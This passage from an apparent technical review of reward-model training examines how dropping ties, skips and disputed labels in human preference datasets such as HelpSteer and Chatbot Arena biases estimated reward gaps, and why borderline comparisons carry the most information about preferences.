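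The teams had practical reasons for these choices. Many disputed labels come from misread requests or missed errors. Wang and colleagues chose the 2-point limit for HelpSteer2 as a compromise, acknowledging that some differences reflect personal preference. For HelpSteer2-Preference, they dropped averaged ties because a score near 0 indicates low confidence and might add noise to training. But dropping ties also discards evidence that a reward gap is small.

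### Why an agreement score of 0.89 says little about difficulty

The HelpSteer3 team reports an agreement score of 0.890 for the finished dataset, using a weighted version of Cohen's kappa on which 0 is chance, 1 is perfect, and large differences count more than small ones. The team calculated the score after removing outliers and excluding comparisons on which annotators' ratings differed widely. Much of the agreement therefore results from this filtering, and the high score does not show that annotators found the comparisons easy.

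Suppose five annotators choose between responses A and B by tossing coins. At least three will always make the same choice. If a developer keeps the three answers that agree most, they will agree perfectly, even though they contain no information about the responses.

HelpSteer2-Preference, by Wang and colleagues, shows how much filtering can raise agreement among real annotators, even though no one changes an answer. Agreement was 0.489 in the raw annotations. It rose to 0.843 after the team kept the three closest scores and excluded comparisons with widely spread scores, and to 0.878 after they also dropped averaged ties. HelpSteer3's 0.890 still includes averaged ties, so the closest comparison is with 0.843.

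In HelpSteer2, agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 in the initial collection to 0.706 and then to 0.791. Filtering explains only part of that rise, because the team also clarified its guidelines.

HelpSteer3-Preference reports no agreement score for the raw annotations. Its specialist annotators may well have agreed more often than HelpSteer2's even before filtering, so a reader can't tell how much of the 0.890 agreement score comes from their expertise and how much from the filters.

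### How often comparisons end in a tie

How much a developer loses by dropping ties depends on what causes them as well as on how common they are.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) examined ties in Chatbot Arena for pairs of models with at least 200 decided votes (votes for a winner). The median tie rate was 11.4% across all these pairs and 21.1% among closely matched pairs, in which each model won between 40% and 60% of the decided votes. The correlation between a pair's tie rate and its margin, meaning how far the winning share was from 50%, was −0.575. Ties were therefore more common where the Bradley–Terry model would predict hard comparisons.

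Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, using three other sets of Arena votes. Between 30% and 40% of the votes were draws, but draws had little to do with how closely the two models were matched. The request mattered more. They had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 requests for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely for the easiest requests and 1.35 times as likely for the most objective ones, presumably because both models gave the same correct answer.

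The two findings may be compatible. Lee compares averages for each pair of models, which smooth out differences between requests, while Tang and colleagues look at individual votes. The two studies may also count different things. In the log that Chen and colleagues studied, ties and "both are bad" votes add up to 35.7%, which suggests that the draws in Tang and colleagues' data include both. Many ties seem to come from requests so easy that no answer was likely to be much better than another, and losing those comparisons does little harm.

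People appear to use a neutral option less when they choose between actions rather than texts. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), ten people judged which of two actions was preferable in each scenario, and they chose "neutral" in 7% of about 23,000 annotations. The researchers kept the neutral answers, splitting each vote equally between the two actions.

Some datasets also leave out weak preferences that annotators recorded. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studies how much a chatbot should draw on what it remembers about a user. Ten participants repeated their comparisons three days later and preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 cases. Agreement was low for pairs in which they had first rated one response "slightly better", so the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" pairs. The test is more reliable as a result, but it can't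 show how the models handle weak preferences.

The following table lists the published rates. They are not directly comparable, because some count votes, some count comparisons and some count annotations.

| Source | Rate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| *HelpSteer3-Preference* | None published | Tasks lost to flags, skips, "neither valid" votes or a wide spread |
| *HelpSteer2-Preference* | Under 10% | Comparisons with fewer than three useful annotations, after skips and "neither valid" votes |
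| *HelpSteer2-Preference* | 10% | Comparisons excluded for a spread above 2 |
| *HelpSteer2-Preference* | 22% | Remaining comparisons that averaged to a tie and did not enter training |
| *HelpSteer2* | About 50% | Individual annotations excluded at any stage |
| *HelpSteer2* | About 10% | Comparisons removed because helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points |
| Chen and colleagues | 18.7% | Arena votes for a tie |
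| Chen and colleagues | 17.0% | Arena votes for "both are bad" |
| Lee | 11.4% | Median tie rate across well-sampled pairs of Arena models |
| Lee | 21.1% | Median tie rate across closely matched pairs of Arena models |
| Tang and colleagues | 30–40% | Votes that ended in a draw in three Arena datasets |
| *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* | 7% | Annotations that favoured neither of two actions |
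| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | 16% | Judgments removed for incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or abnormal behaviour (151 of 972) |

HelpSteer2-Preference gives the most complete account of its exclusions. It dropped about 30% of its comparisons, either because they exceeded the spread limit or because their ratings averaged to a tie, and kept 7,118.

Wang and colleagues show the distribution of averaged scores for HelpSteer3-Preference only in a chart. In the general, science and programming subsets, the most common scores are near −2 and 2. In the multilingual subset, the peak is near 0, the part of the scale where comparisons drop out of training. Wang and colleagues suggest that the multilingual requests may have been easier, so that the models' answers differed less, or that the contractor for the other three subsets may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgments.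 If the second explanation is right, the choice of contractor affects which comparisons count as ties.

Much less is known about the data behind commercial models. In 2024, the HelpSteer2 team observed that the developers of most leading models, both proprietary and open, had shared little detail about their preference data. Without rates for ties, skips and exclusions, outsiders can't estimate how many hard comparisons these developers drop.

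### What annotators disagree about

A disagreement filter may remove noise or real differences in preference, depending on why people disagree. Zhang and colleagues studied this using the individual annotations behind HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 comparisons with four annotators each. They counted a comparison as diverging if annotators favoured different responses and at least one had more than a slight preference. Preferences diverged in 39% of MultiPref comparisons and 24% of HelpSteer2 comparisons. In 11% of all MultiPref comparisons and 15% of all HelpSteer2 comparisons, at least two annotators significantly preferred opposite responses.

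The HelpSteer2 filter removed only about 10% of comparisons, so at least 14% had diverging preferences but stayed in the public dataset. The combined scores there don't show the disagreement.

Zhang and colleagues then sorted samples of these disagreements by cause. The shares in the table add up to more than 100% because some disagreements have more than one cause.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
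|---|---|---|
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste, often in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
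| Errors, invented facts or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Errors played a part in at most a quarter of the disagreements, and in those cases annotators may have noticed the same error but weighed it differently. A filter that treats disagreement as a sign of bad data therefore mostly removes disputes about style and unclear requests. Every response has a length and a format, so the way a reward model treats these aspects of style affects all its scores.

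The two zeros in the HelpSteer2 column mean that Zhang and colleagues found no disputes over safety refusals in their HelpSteer2 sample, although such disputes were common in MultiPref. HelpSteer2's guidelines told annotators to flag unsafe content, so the comparisons most likely to provoke these disputes were probably removed before anyone could disagree about them. A low rate of disagreement can therefore result from earlier filtering.

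*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) reanalysed MultiPref, in which two crowdworkers and two experts annotated each comparison. The two experts gave different answers on 50.1% of comparisons. The members of each pair agreed with each other on only 27.6% of comparisons, and even then the experts and the crowdworkers often gave different answers. All four annotators gave the same answer, counting a tie as an answer, on only about 21% of comparisons. A developer who insisted on full agreement would discard the other 79%.

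Jha divided the comparisons into three groups by the difference in quality between the two models. In every group, the experts' majority answer differed from the crowdworkers' in 48% to 51% of cases, so the size of the reward gap seems to explain little of the disagreement.

Most datasets do not allow this kind of check. Jha notes that the HelpSteer2 release contains combined scores without annotators' identities, and that in PRISM, another public dataset, only one person rates each conversation. Ratings from a single annotator can't show which comparisons people would disagree on.

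Agreement among annotators can also depend on whom a developer hires. In 9.2% of the MultiPref comparisons where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other, the experts preferred one response and the crowdworkers preferred the other. A developer who hired only experts and one who hired only crowdworkers would both have recorded full agreement on these comparisons, but their reward models would have learned opposite preferences.

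## What discarding ties and skips does to the reward estimate

Discarding any answer loses some information, and it can also bias the reward estimate, depending on why the answer is missing. Two datasets that have lost the same number of comparisons can therefore produce quite different estimates.

### Why an answer is missing

Some answers are missing at random. If a server fault deletes a tenth of all comparisons, regardless of their content or how people answered them, the learner's estimates become noisier but not biased.

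Other answers are missing for reasons recorded in the data. For example, a developer might delete every comparison about medicine. This doesn't change how likely each answer is in the remaining comparisons, so a reward fitted to them is still correct for the subjects they cover. But the fit has no direct evidence about medicine and depends there on whatever carries over from other subjects. The same reasoning applies to active learners, because they choose comparisons using earlier answers that are all in the data. If the learner's model of the person is right, avoiding hard comparisons leaves parts of the reward unexamined but doesn't bias the rest.

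Missing answers cause trouble when they are missing because of what they were or would have been. For example, Meta's safety data for Llama 2 left out every comparison where the annotator preferred an unsafe response to a safe one. If annotators prefer the safe response 80% of the time, the stored data will put that figure at 100%, and collecting more data the same way will not correct it.

Dropping ties and filtering out disagreements both remove comparisons because of the annotators' own judgments. Some skips have a reason visible in the question, as when an annotator skips everything on number theory, but an annotator who skips whenever two responses look equally good is in effect reporting a tie. Removing whole annotators can matter just as much. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of harm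 on 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by over 13 points on a 100-point scale.

### When removal changes the estimated gap

Even when the answer triggers the removal, bias does not always follow. Suppose that people who had to choose between A and B would do so as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. Let k_A be the share of choices for A that survive in the data, and k_B the share of choices for B. Removal multiplies the odds of A over B by k_A/k_B, so a fit to the surviving answers gives

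fitted gap = true gap + ln(k_A / k_B)

A pipeline can drop 90% of the answers without biasing the reward estimate if both options lose the same proportion. If it drops half the choices for B and none of those for A, the estimated reward gap between A and B rises by 0.69. The effect of dropping ties therefore depends on which choices become ties. Statisticians have two standard models of this, and *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes both.

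Davidson's model, from 1970, starts from the principle that the odds of choosing A over B should depend only on the strengths of the two options. If d is the reward gap, the three possible answers have probabilities in the proportions

A : tie : B = e^(d/2) : 2ν : e^(−d/2)

where ν sets how readily people declare ties. With ν = 1, two equally good options tie half the time. The odds of A over B are e^d whatever the value of ν, and those are exactly the Bradley–Terry odds. With ν = 1 and a true gap of 1, people choose A 39% of the time and B 14% of the time, and declare a tie the other 47%. The decided comparisons split 73 to 27, as they should for a gap of 1. Dropping the ties loses nearly half the data but does not bias the gap.

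The other model, which Rao and Kupper published in 1967, assumes that people cannot perceive small differences. A person perceives the reward gap with some random error and declares a tie unless the perceived difference exceeds a threshold α:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(d − α)))

P(B) = 1 / (1 + e^(d + α))

All remaining answers are ties. The table shows the results for a threshold of 1. The third column gives the gap that a Bradley–Terry fit returns if the developer drops ties, and the last column gives the gap it returns if people have to choose and toss a coin to settle ties.

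| True gap | A / B / tie | Fit with ties dropped | Fit with ties settled by coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% / 27% / 46% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 38% / 18% / 44% | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 50% / 12% / 38% | 1.43 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 73% / 5% / 22% | 2.74 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 88% / 2% / 10% | 3.89 | 2.61 |

If people report a tie whenever the difference they perceive is below a threshold, dropping ties exaggerates every reward gap except 0. A choice for the worse option usually rests on a small perceived difference, so it is more likely to become a tie. At a true gap of 1, 32% of the choices that would have gone to A, the better option, become ties, compared with 56% of those that would have gone to B.

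The exaggeration never changes which of two options is ahead, but it is proportionally larger for small gaps. Very small gaps grow by 46%, a gap of 3 grows by 30%, and no gap grows by more than the threshold. This can distort trade-offs between features. Suppose the reward is a sum of features, and the learner estimates each one from pairs that differ only in that feature. One robot movement has three advantages worth 1 each, and another has a single advantage worth 3.2, so the second is better by 0.2. With ties dropped, the learned advantages add up to 4.30 for the first movement and 4.11 for the second, so the robot picks the wrong one. The loss is small because this distortion mainly overturns close decisions, but it is larger when one big advantage has to outweigh many small ones.

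### Which model describes people

The statistician H. A. David questioned Davidson's model because ties between two players don't affect the estimated gap between them. Edwards (2025), in *Drawn Games and Tied Pools*, gives an example from chess. If one player wins 48 games and the other 24, with no draws, the model estimates that the first is twice as strong. If they instead win 32 and 8 and draw 32, their scores are the same, counting a draw as half a win, but the model estimates that the first is four times as strong. Edwards finds this undesirable because many draws suggest that the players are closely matched. The proposed remedy is to estimate the players' strengths first and their tendency to draw afterwards, which agrees with the simpler practice of counting a draw as half a win.

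Counting ties as half-wins also biases the reward estimate. On average, it has the same effect as deciding each tie by a coin toss, so it shrinks a gap of 1 to 0.80 under the threshold model and halves every gap exactly under Davidson's model with ν = 1. A developer who keeps ties as half-wins can therefore end up with a less accurate estimate than one who discards them.

Votes on chatbots offer some evidence of this. Chatbot Arena's rating system has treated a draw as both a win and a loss, which pulls the two models' ratings together. Tang and colleagues replayed three sets of Arena votes in order, predicting each result from the ratings so far, then repeated this without updating the ratings after draws. Skipping those updates improved predictions in all four rating systems, by 0.5% to 3.0% in relative terms when averaged over the datasets, even though the test still included draws. Skipping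 the same number of updates at random made almost no difference.

Their finding that ties depended little on how closely two models were matched also counts against Davidson's model and the threshold model, which make ties much rarer as the gap between models grows. If ties come mostly from easy requests, they remove wins and losses in roughly equal proportion, so dropping them does little harm. But Lee found more ties between closely matched models. Lee discards ties deliberately as a best case, and reports that other ways of handling them reduce the estimated margins and increase the number of judgments needed to tell two models apart.

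*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) fits 30 versions of the Bradley–Terry, Rao–Kupper and Davidson models to Arena data, including one that ignores ties and more flexible ones that generalise the classical formulas. Telling these models apart takes many votes on each pair, which reward-model datasets rarely have.

### Keeping only unanimous answers

A disagreement filter can distort gaps far more than dropping ties. Suppose n people independently answer the same comparison, and the developer keeps it only if they all agree. The odds of A over B among the surviving comparisons are the original odds raised to the power n, so

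fitted gap = n × true gap

When the true reward gap is 1 and only comparisons on which all three annotators agree are kept, 41% of comparisons remain. Of those, 95% favour the better option, so the fitted gap is 3. With five annotators, 21% remain and the fitted gap is 5. A majority vote among three annotators discards no comparisons but still raises the fitted gap from 1 to 1.53, because it replaces three answers that may disagree with a single label.

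If every comparison had the same number of annotators and everyone had the same preferences, a unanimity filter would multiply all reward gaps by the same number and leave every trade-off intact. Real datasets meet neither condition. HelpSteer3-Preference, for example, had between three and five annotators per comparison. When preferences differ, the filter suppresses the minority's. If 70% of annotators prefer detailed answers and 30% prefer short ones, unanimous groups of three prefer the detailed answer 93% of the time, so the reward model learns that almost everyone prefers detail.

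Unanimous data also put no upper limit on the estimated reward gap. If every stored answer to a comparison favours A, the training penalty keeps falling as the gap grows, from 0.05 at a gap of 3 to 0.00005 at a gap of 10, so the maximum-likelihood gap is infinite. In practice, the size of the gap depends on when training stops and on other comparisons with the same features, which may favour different gaps, rather than on the answers to this comparison.

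### Training that takes ties into account

Two groups applied the classical tie models to language models in 2024. In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) considered annotators who follow the threshold model but have no tie option and settle their ties at random. They proved that a Bradley–Terry fit then shrinks the gaps, as in the last column of the table, even with unlimited data. Their theorem covers forced choice, not dropping ties, which has the opposite effect. It also requires ties to be settled at random. If people instead follow whatever slight difference they perceive, a forced choice under the threshold model recovers the true gap. The HelpSteer2-Preference annotators apparently did not all choose at random, since they showed a consistent preference in nearly half the pairs that they had rated as equally helpful.

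Liu and colleagues tested their method on simulated answers from a known reward. A reward model that allowed for ties estimated the gaps slightly better than a Bradley–Terry model, with an average error 0.02 to 0.04 lower, and its advantage grew with the threshold. They then corrected for the predicted shrinkage while training a 160-million-parameter language model on Anthropic's public HH-RLHF data, which contains over 160,000 forced choices. Accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 53.3% to 60.4% at the best threshold. The correction only stretches gaps, so it shouldn't change which answer scores higher in a model that already fits each pair well. Some of the gain may therefore come from how the correction affects the training of a very small model. In a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the corrected version won 56% of decided comparisons against the ordinary one according to one AI judge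 and 54% according to another.

In a further experiment, Liu and colleagues had two language models label ties in HH-RLHF because human data were scarce. One found 847 ties and the other found 3,553. When the training data contained more of these ties, the method that modelled them gained a larger advantage over ordinary direct preference optimisation. But the ordinary method had to treat one answer in each tied pair as the winner, so the experiment is better evidence of the harm of inventing winners than of the harm of leaving ties out.

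Chen and colleagues compared training with and without ties more directly, mostly in machine translation. For each sentence, a language model wrote 32 translations and an automatic metric scored them. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Adding tied pairs to ordinary direct preference optimisation, with the slightly higher-scoring translation as the winner, made the translations worse. Models trained on the same pairs using methods based on the Davidson and Rao–Kupper models translated about as well as the model trained only on clear pairs, and stayed closer to the original language model.

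On this evidence, dropping ties did not reduce output quality, but it left the reward badly wrong about ties. On held-out tied pairs, the model trained only on clear pairs gave a probability close to 100% that one translation was preferred. Its reward gaps on those pairs had a standard deviation of 13.2, compared with 1.3 for the Rao–Kupper version and 2.0 for the Davidson version. A Rao–Kupper rule that sorted pairs into ties and clear preferences recognised 33% of ties when it used the gaps from the model trained only on clear pairs, and 72% when it used the gaps from the model trained with ties. This contrast is partly due to the design, because the clear pairs were the most extreme of 32 candidates. A dataset that dropped ties but kept moderate preferences might not produce such large errors.

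*When Labelers Stay Silent*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, lets labellers declare a tie when they can't distinguish two responses, sorts the ties into "Both-Good" and "Both-Bad", and uses them in training. With ties handled this way, labels from small AI models produced better-aligned systems than forced choices by large models or human experts. The paper concludes that respecting the limits of a labeller's judgment matters more than making the labeller more capable. That is plausible for responses of nearly equal quality, but less plausible for a proof with a hidden error, because a labeller who declares a tie still has not found the error.

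Many developers still drop ties. Chen and colleagues note that Meta trained Llama 3 on responses that annotators marked "better" or "significantly better" than the alternative, and discarded pairs of similar responses. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates how each annotator tends to err and infers the most probable true preference, which may be a tie. It then removes the predicted ties, because its training method needs one response in each pair to be preferred.

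### What a tie can correct

Ties can also supply information that decided comparisons lack. A choice for A shows only that A's reward is probably higher, whereas a genuine tie shows that the two rewards are equal, so any feature that differs between two otherwise identical options should carry no weight. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* (Thornley, Semendinger and Moya, 2026) describes a way to use this, which is to add pairs of equally good responses to the training data and pick the winner of each pair at random. For exact ties this is consistent with the Bradley–Terry model, which predicts a 50/50 split. If the reward gives weight to an irrelevant feature that differs between the responses, it will sometimes strongly favor the response labeled as the loser. The penalty for a wrong prediction exceeds the benefit of a right one, so training reduces the weight.

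The researchers tested this on a small language model that recommended hotels. A hotel's true value depended on price, location, star rating and amenities, but in training it was almost perfectly correlated with irrelevant details such as street number and lobby size. Trained only on decided comparisons, the model was right 92% of the time while that correlation held and 64% of the time when the researchers reversed it. Adding 30% ties in which the irrelevant details differed strongly raised accuracy under the reversed correlation from 64% to 87%, while adding ties in which those details differed little raised it to 77%. In a separate experiment with a simpler neural network, increasing the number of decided comparisons from 2,000 to 128,000 left accuracy under reversal at around 25%.

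Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, worked out which ties help most. In a model whose reward is a weighted sum of features, a tie's effect on training is proportional to tanh(m/2), where m is the reward gap the model currently assigns to the tied pair. The effect is zero at a gap of 0, about half its maximum at a gap of 1, and close to the maximum at a gap of 4. Discarding a tie therefore loses no training signal if the model already assigns the pair equal rewards, but it can lose a great deal if the model assigns a large gap to a pair that people judge equal.

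In both studies, the researchers built the tied pairs themselves, so they knew the options were equally good or nearly so. An annotator's tie is weaker evidence of equality. Under the threshold model, people declare a tie 38% of the time when the true gap is 1, and training on those pairs with random winners would shrink the estimate of a real difference.

### When abstaining locates the boundary

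An annotator who declines to answer can be more informative than one who answers. *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers* (Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi, 2016) studies a learner that looks for the boundary where the correct answer changes from 0 to 1. The labeller may answer wrongly or abstain, and abstains more often close to the boundary.

The same idea applies to a robot learning how its user trades speed against distance. It repeatedly offers the user a choice between a cautious movement and a faster one that passes 10 centimetres closer. The user prefers the cautious movement if the other is only slightly faster, but switches if it is much faster. The boundary is the speed advantage that exactly makes up for the lost distance, and near it the user often can't decide.

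The algorithm starts with a range that contains the boundary and repeatedly asks about the points a quarter, half and three quarters of the way along it. If the user answers significantly more often at the first point than at the middle one, the boundary must be closer to the middle, so the algorithm discards the first quarter of the range. It applies the same test at the other end. It also checks the answers themselves, and acts on whichever evidence becomes conclusive first. Each round cuts the range to three quarters of its length.

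How much the abstentions help depends on how they are distributed. In one version of the problem, the chance of an answer and the labeller's advantage over guessing both rise in proportion to the distance from the boundary. The number of questions then grows roughly as 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error. If the abstention rate only has to stay below such a limit, and may be flat in places, the bound is roughly 1/ε³. Halving the error then takes about eight times as many questions instead of twice as many. In the first case, Yan and colleagues show that an algorithm could ignore the answers and still be close to optimal. They argue that abstentions, unlike wrong answers, never mislead the learner.

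That holds only if abstentions do not become rarer closer to the boundary. Yan and colleagues give an example in which the labeller abstains 68% of the time throughout a region around the boundary. Abstentions in that region give no information about where the boundary is, so the learner has to rely on the noisy answers.

Abstentions can also mislead the algorithm about where a preference switches if people skip because they cannot check the options. Suppose annotators compare one short proof with rivals of increasing length, and skip more often as the rival gets longer. On a scale of length from 0 to 1, their true preference switches at 0.2. The algorithm gets more answers at 0.25 than at 0.5, so it places the boundary nearer 0.5 and discards everything below 0.25, including the true boundary. Asking more people would only increase its confidence in the wrong estimate.

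A learner can allow for labellers who do not know the answer. In *Bayesian Active Learning With Abstention Feedbacks* (2019), labellers with a "knowledge blind spot" abstain at a rate the learner does not know in advance, and the learner adapts its questions to each labeller. Developers can also make blind spots less common. In the annotation exercise in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, annotators with degrees in science or engineering saw a reference answer beside the two responses, so a tie was more likely to mean that the responses were equally good.

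Dropping skips can reverse a preference, whereas dropping ties under the threshold model never does. Suppose 100 annotators compare a valid proof with a flawed one, and 60 would pick the valid proof if they had to choose. The 40 who prefer the flawed proof are confident and always answer. Half of the other 60 realise that they cannot follow one of the steps, and skip. The data then contain 30 choices for the valid proof and 40 for the flawed one. The fitted reward gap between the valid and flawed proofs is −0.29, instead of the 0.41 it would be if everyone had chosen, so the reward model scores the flawed proof higher.

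## What easy comparisons cannot reveal about a reward

Suppose a developer doesn't discard any answers in a biased way, so the stored answers accurately reflect what people chose. If every comparison was easy, very different rewards may still fit those answers. How widely those rewards can differ depends on whether people make mistakes and on what makes the missing comparisons hard.

### Why borderline decisions reveal a preference

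*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) studies a learner that watches someone make yes-or-no decisions without knowing all the facts. In the main example, an emergency-room doctor decides whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. The patient's records and test results imply a probability q of a heart attack. Treating a healthy patient carries a loss of c, and failing to treat a sick one carries a loss of 1 − c. The number c is enough to describe the doctor's preferences, because rescaling both losses together never changes a decision.

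The expected cost of treating is c(1 − q), and the expected cost of not treating is (1 − c)q. The first is no greater than the second exactly when

q ≥ c

so c is the threshold at which the doctor starts to treat. A doctor with c = 0.2 considers a missed heart attack four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, and treats anyone whose probability is at least 20%.

Clear cases reveal nothing about c, since every doctor treats at 100% and nobody treats at 0%. If the doctor treats at 30% but not at 10%, the learner can infer that c lies between 0.1 and 0.3. To narrow this range, it needs decisions closer to the threshold. Laidlaw and Russell prove that it can estimate c to within ε, with a failure rate of at most δ, from

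ln(2/δ) / (p_c ε)

decisions. Here p_c is roughly the density of cases near the threshold, which is 1 if q takes every value between 0 and 1 equally often. The proof is short. The learner needs one decision within ε above the threshold and one within ε below it. Each decision has a chance of at least p_c ε of landing in either band, so the chance that m decisions all miss a given band is at most e^(−m p_c ε).

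With the precision and failure rate both set to 0.05, the formula gives about 74 decisions at a density of 1, where 10% of patients fall within 0.05 of the threshold, and about 738 at a density of 0.1, where only 1% do. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, though no method can guarantee the same result with fewer than about 6 and 58 decisions respectively. A filter that removes nine in ten borderline cases therefore means the learner must watch about ten times as many decisions for the same guarantee.

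If no decision involves any uncertainty, c cannot be learned. For any ε below 0.25 and any learning method, there is some c for which the estimate is wrong by at least ε at least half the time, no matter how many decisions the learner observes.

Laidlaw and Russell also consider people who ignore some of the evidence. If the learner knows which evidence they use, the same number of decisions is enough. If it doesn't, their bound on the number of decisions grows as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, and in some cases even unlimited data is not enough. In their example, one person has a threshold of 0.4 and looks at one measurement, another has a threshold of 0.6 and looks at a different one, and the two make identical decisions in every case.

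### Uncertainty about facts and about wishes

In an appendix, Laidlaw and Russell argue that these theorems do not contradict Bıyık and colleagues' case for asking easy questions, although they seem to. They accept that decisions near the threshold are probably the hardest to make, but point out that a learner has to see such decisions to identify the preference exactly. They conclude that there is a trade-off between how easy a decision is for the person and how much it can reveal about their preferences.

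That is a fair reading of both results, but the two kinds of uncertainty differ. The doctor is uncertain about a fact, whether the patient is having a heart attack, but applies the threshold without error even when q is 20.1%, so decisions near the threshold are as reliable as any others. A person who compares two robot movements may see everything relevant and still be unsure which they prefer, and if the movements are nearly equal, their choice is close to random. The theorems show how valuable hard decisions are when people make them reliably, but not how often people do so.

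### A trade-off that confident answers leave open

A small example makes it possible to compare the two arguments. Suppose a language model's answers have scores for safety and helpfulness, and a user's reward is

reward = w × safety + (1 − w) × helpfulness

The user's true w is 0.45, so helpfulness counts slightly more than safety. The learner offers a choice between a safe answer, which scores 1 on safety and 0 on helpfulness, and a helpful one, which scores 0 on safety and k on helpfulness. Their rewards are w and (1 − w)k, so a user who never makes mistakes picks the safe answer when w is greater than k/(1 + k). This is the doctor's rule, with w as the threshold and k/(1 + k) in place of q.

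The user prefers the safe answer by 0.31 at k = 0.25 and the helpful answer by 1.75 at k = 4. Both choices are easy, and together they show only that w lies between 0.2 and 0.8. If the user never makes mistakes, repeating these two questions gives no more information about w.

At k = 1, the user prefers the helpful answer by just 0.10. The learner can't infer this preference from the two confident answers, because w = 0.3 and w = 0.7 both fit them but imply opposite choices at k = 1.

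A wrong guess there loses only 0.10 in reward, but the same gap in the data also affects choices where more is at stake. A learner that settles on w = 0.7 will also pick the safe answer at k = 2, where the user prefers the helpful one by 0.65. If the learner asked about k = 1, it would find that w is below 0.5, and three more well-chosen questions would narrow the range for w to less than 0.04. These questions would get closer and closer to k = 0.82, where the user is indifferent.

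Easy questions can also hide disagreement between people. Suppose 73% of users have w = 0.25 and the other 27% have w = 0.75. They all pick the safe answer at k = 0.25 and the helpful one at k = 4, so the data show perfect agreement. At k = 1, the two groups prefer different answers, each by 0.50.

### What mistakes reveal

Real users make mistakes, and Skalse and colleagues showed that these mistakes carry information about reward gaps. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability p that the user picks the safe answer, using the reward gap multiplied by β, the sharpness of the user's judgment. When β = 10, the user picks the safe answer 96% of the time at k = 0.25, 27% of the time at k = 1, and about once in 40 million answers at k = 4.

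Answers to the question at k = 0.25 now provide more than a lower limit on w, because the error rate depends on w. The rate is 4.2% if w is 0.45 but would be 1.2% if w were 0.55. With enough answers, the learner could estimate the error rate precisely, work out w and predict the choice at k = 1 without asking about it. If the model of mistakes is right, the easy question is therefore enough to determine the reward, but learning it this way is slow.

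The amount of information in one answer shows how slow. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, gives the Fisher information about the reward gap as β²p(1 − p). Raising w by a small amount changes the gap by 1 + k times that amount, so the information about w is

(1 + k)² β² p(1 − p)

The standard error after n answers is roughly 1 divided by the square root of n times this figure.

| Question, at sharpness 10 | User picks the safe answer | Information about w per answer | Answers needed for a standard error of 0.02 |
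|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.25 | 96% | 6.3 | About 400 |
| k = 1 | 27% | 78.6 | About 32 |
| k = 4 | Almost never | 0.00006 | About 40 million |

One answer at k = 1 is about as useful as 12 at k = 0.25, and an answer to the easiest question is almost useless. Information gain is also highest at k = 1. For a learner that considers every w between 0.2 and 0.8 equally likely, it is 0.61 bits at k = 1 and 0.13 bits at k = 0.25. Such a learner would ask the question this user finds hard, unless a penalty or a filter prevented it.

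To learn from error rates, the learner also needs to know the user's sharpness. Suppose the true sharpness is 13 but the learner assumes 10. At k = 0.25, the user makes fewer mistakes than the learner expects, so it estimates w at 0.525 and picks the wrong answer at k = 1. More answers at k = 0.25 only make it more confident in that estimate. Had it asked at k = 1 instead, it would have estimated w at 0.435 and chosen correctly, despite the same false assumption. Most answers favour the better option whatever the sharpness, so the learner can tell from a close question which side of the boundary the user is on, even if it misjudges how often they make mistakes. Asking both questions would expose the false assumption, provided that the user's judgment is equally sharp on both.

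### Close differences and hidden differences

Sharpness may well vary between questions. Xing calls a comparison "hard because close" if the options have nearly equal rewards, and "hard because hidden" if the rewards differ a lot but people would need considerable effort to notice. In Xing's model, each comparison has its own sharpness, which is lower when people pay less attention to what matters.

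Suppose the safety difference at k = 1 is hard to see, so the user's sharpness there is only 2, while it remains 10 at k = 0.25. The user then picks the helpful answer 55% of the time at k = 1, and each answer carries 4.0 units of information about w. An answer to the easy question, at k = 0.25, carries 6.3 units, about 1.6 times as much. The two questions are equally informative when sharpness at k = 1 is about 2.5.

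Which question to ask therefore depends on why the comparison is hard. If the options are just close in value, the hard comparison is the most useful one. If people cannot see the difference, more answers of the same kind add little, and the developer should first make the difference easier to see. Xing similarly argues that, in active learning, choosing questions well cannot make up for a lack of attention.

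A lower bound from the same paper shows that more answers are needed when human judgment is less sharp. To identify the better of two options whose rewards differ by 0.10, with at most a 5% chance of error, any method needs at least 4 answers at a sharpness of 10 and at least 82 at a sharpness of 2. At a sharpness of 0, no number of answers is enough, because they split evenly, as they would for a perfect tie, whatever the rewards are.

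The learner cannot tell from choices alone whether a question is hard because the options have similar rewards or because the human's judgment is imprecise. A 55/45 split could come from a tiny reward gap and sharp judgment or from a large gap and blurred judgment, because the choice probability depends only on the product of gap and sharpness. Xing proves that this ambiguity remains even with unlimited data, unless there is some further restriction on how sharpness varies. Other evidence, such as response times, could help separate the two.

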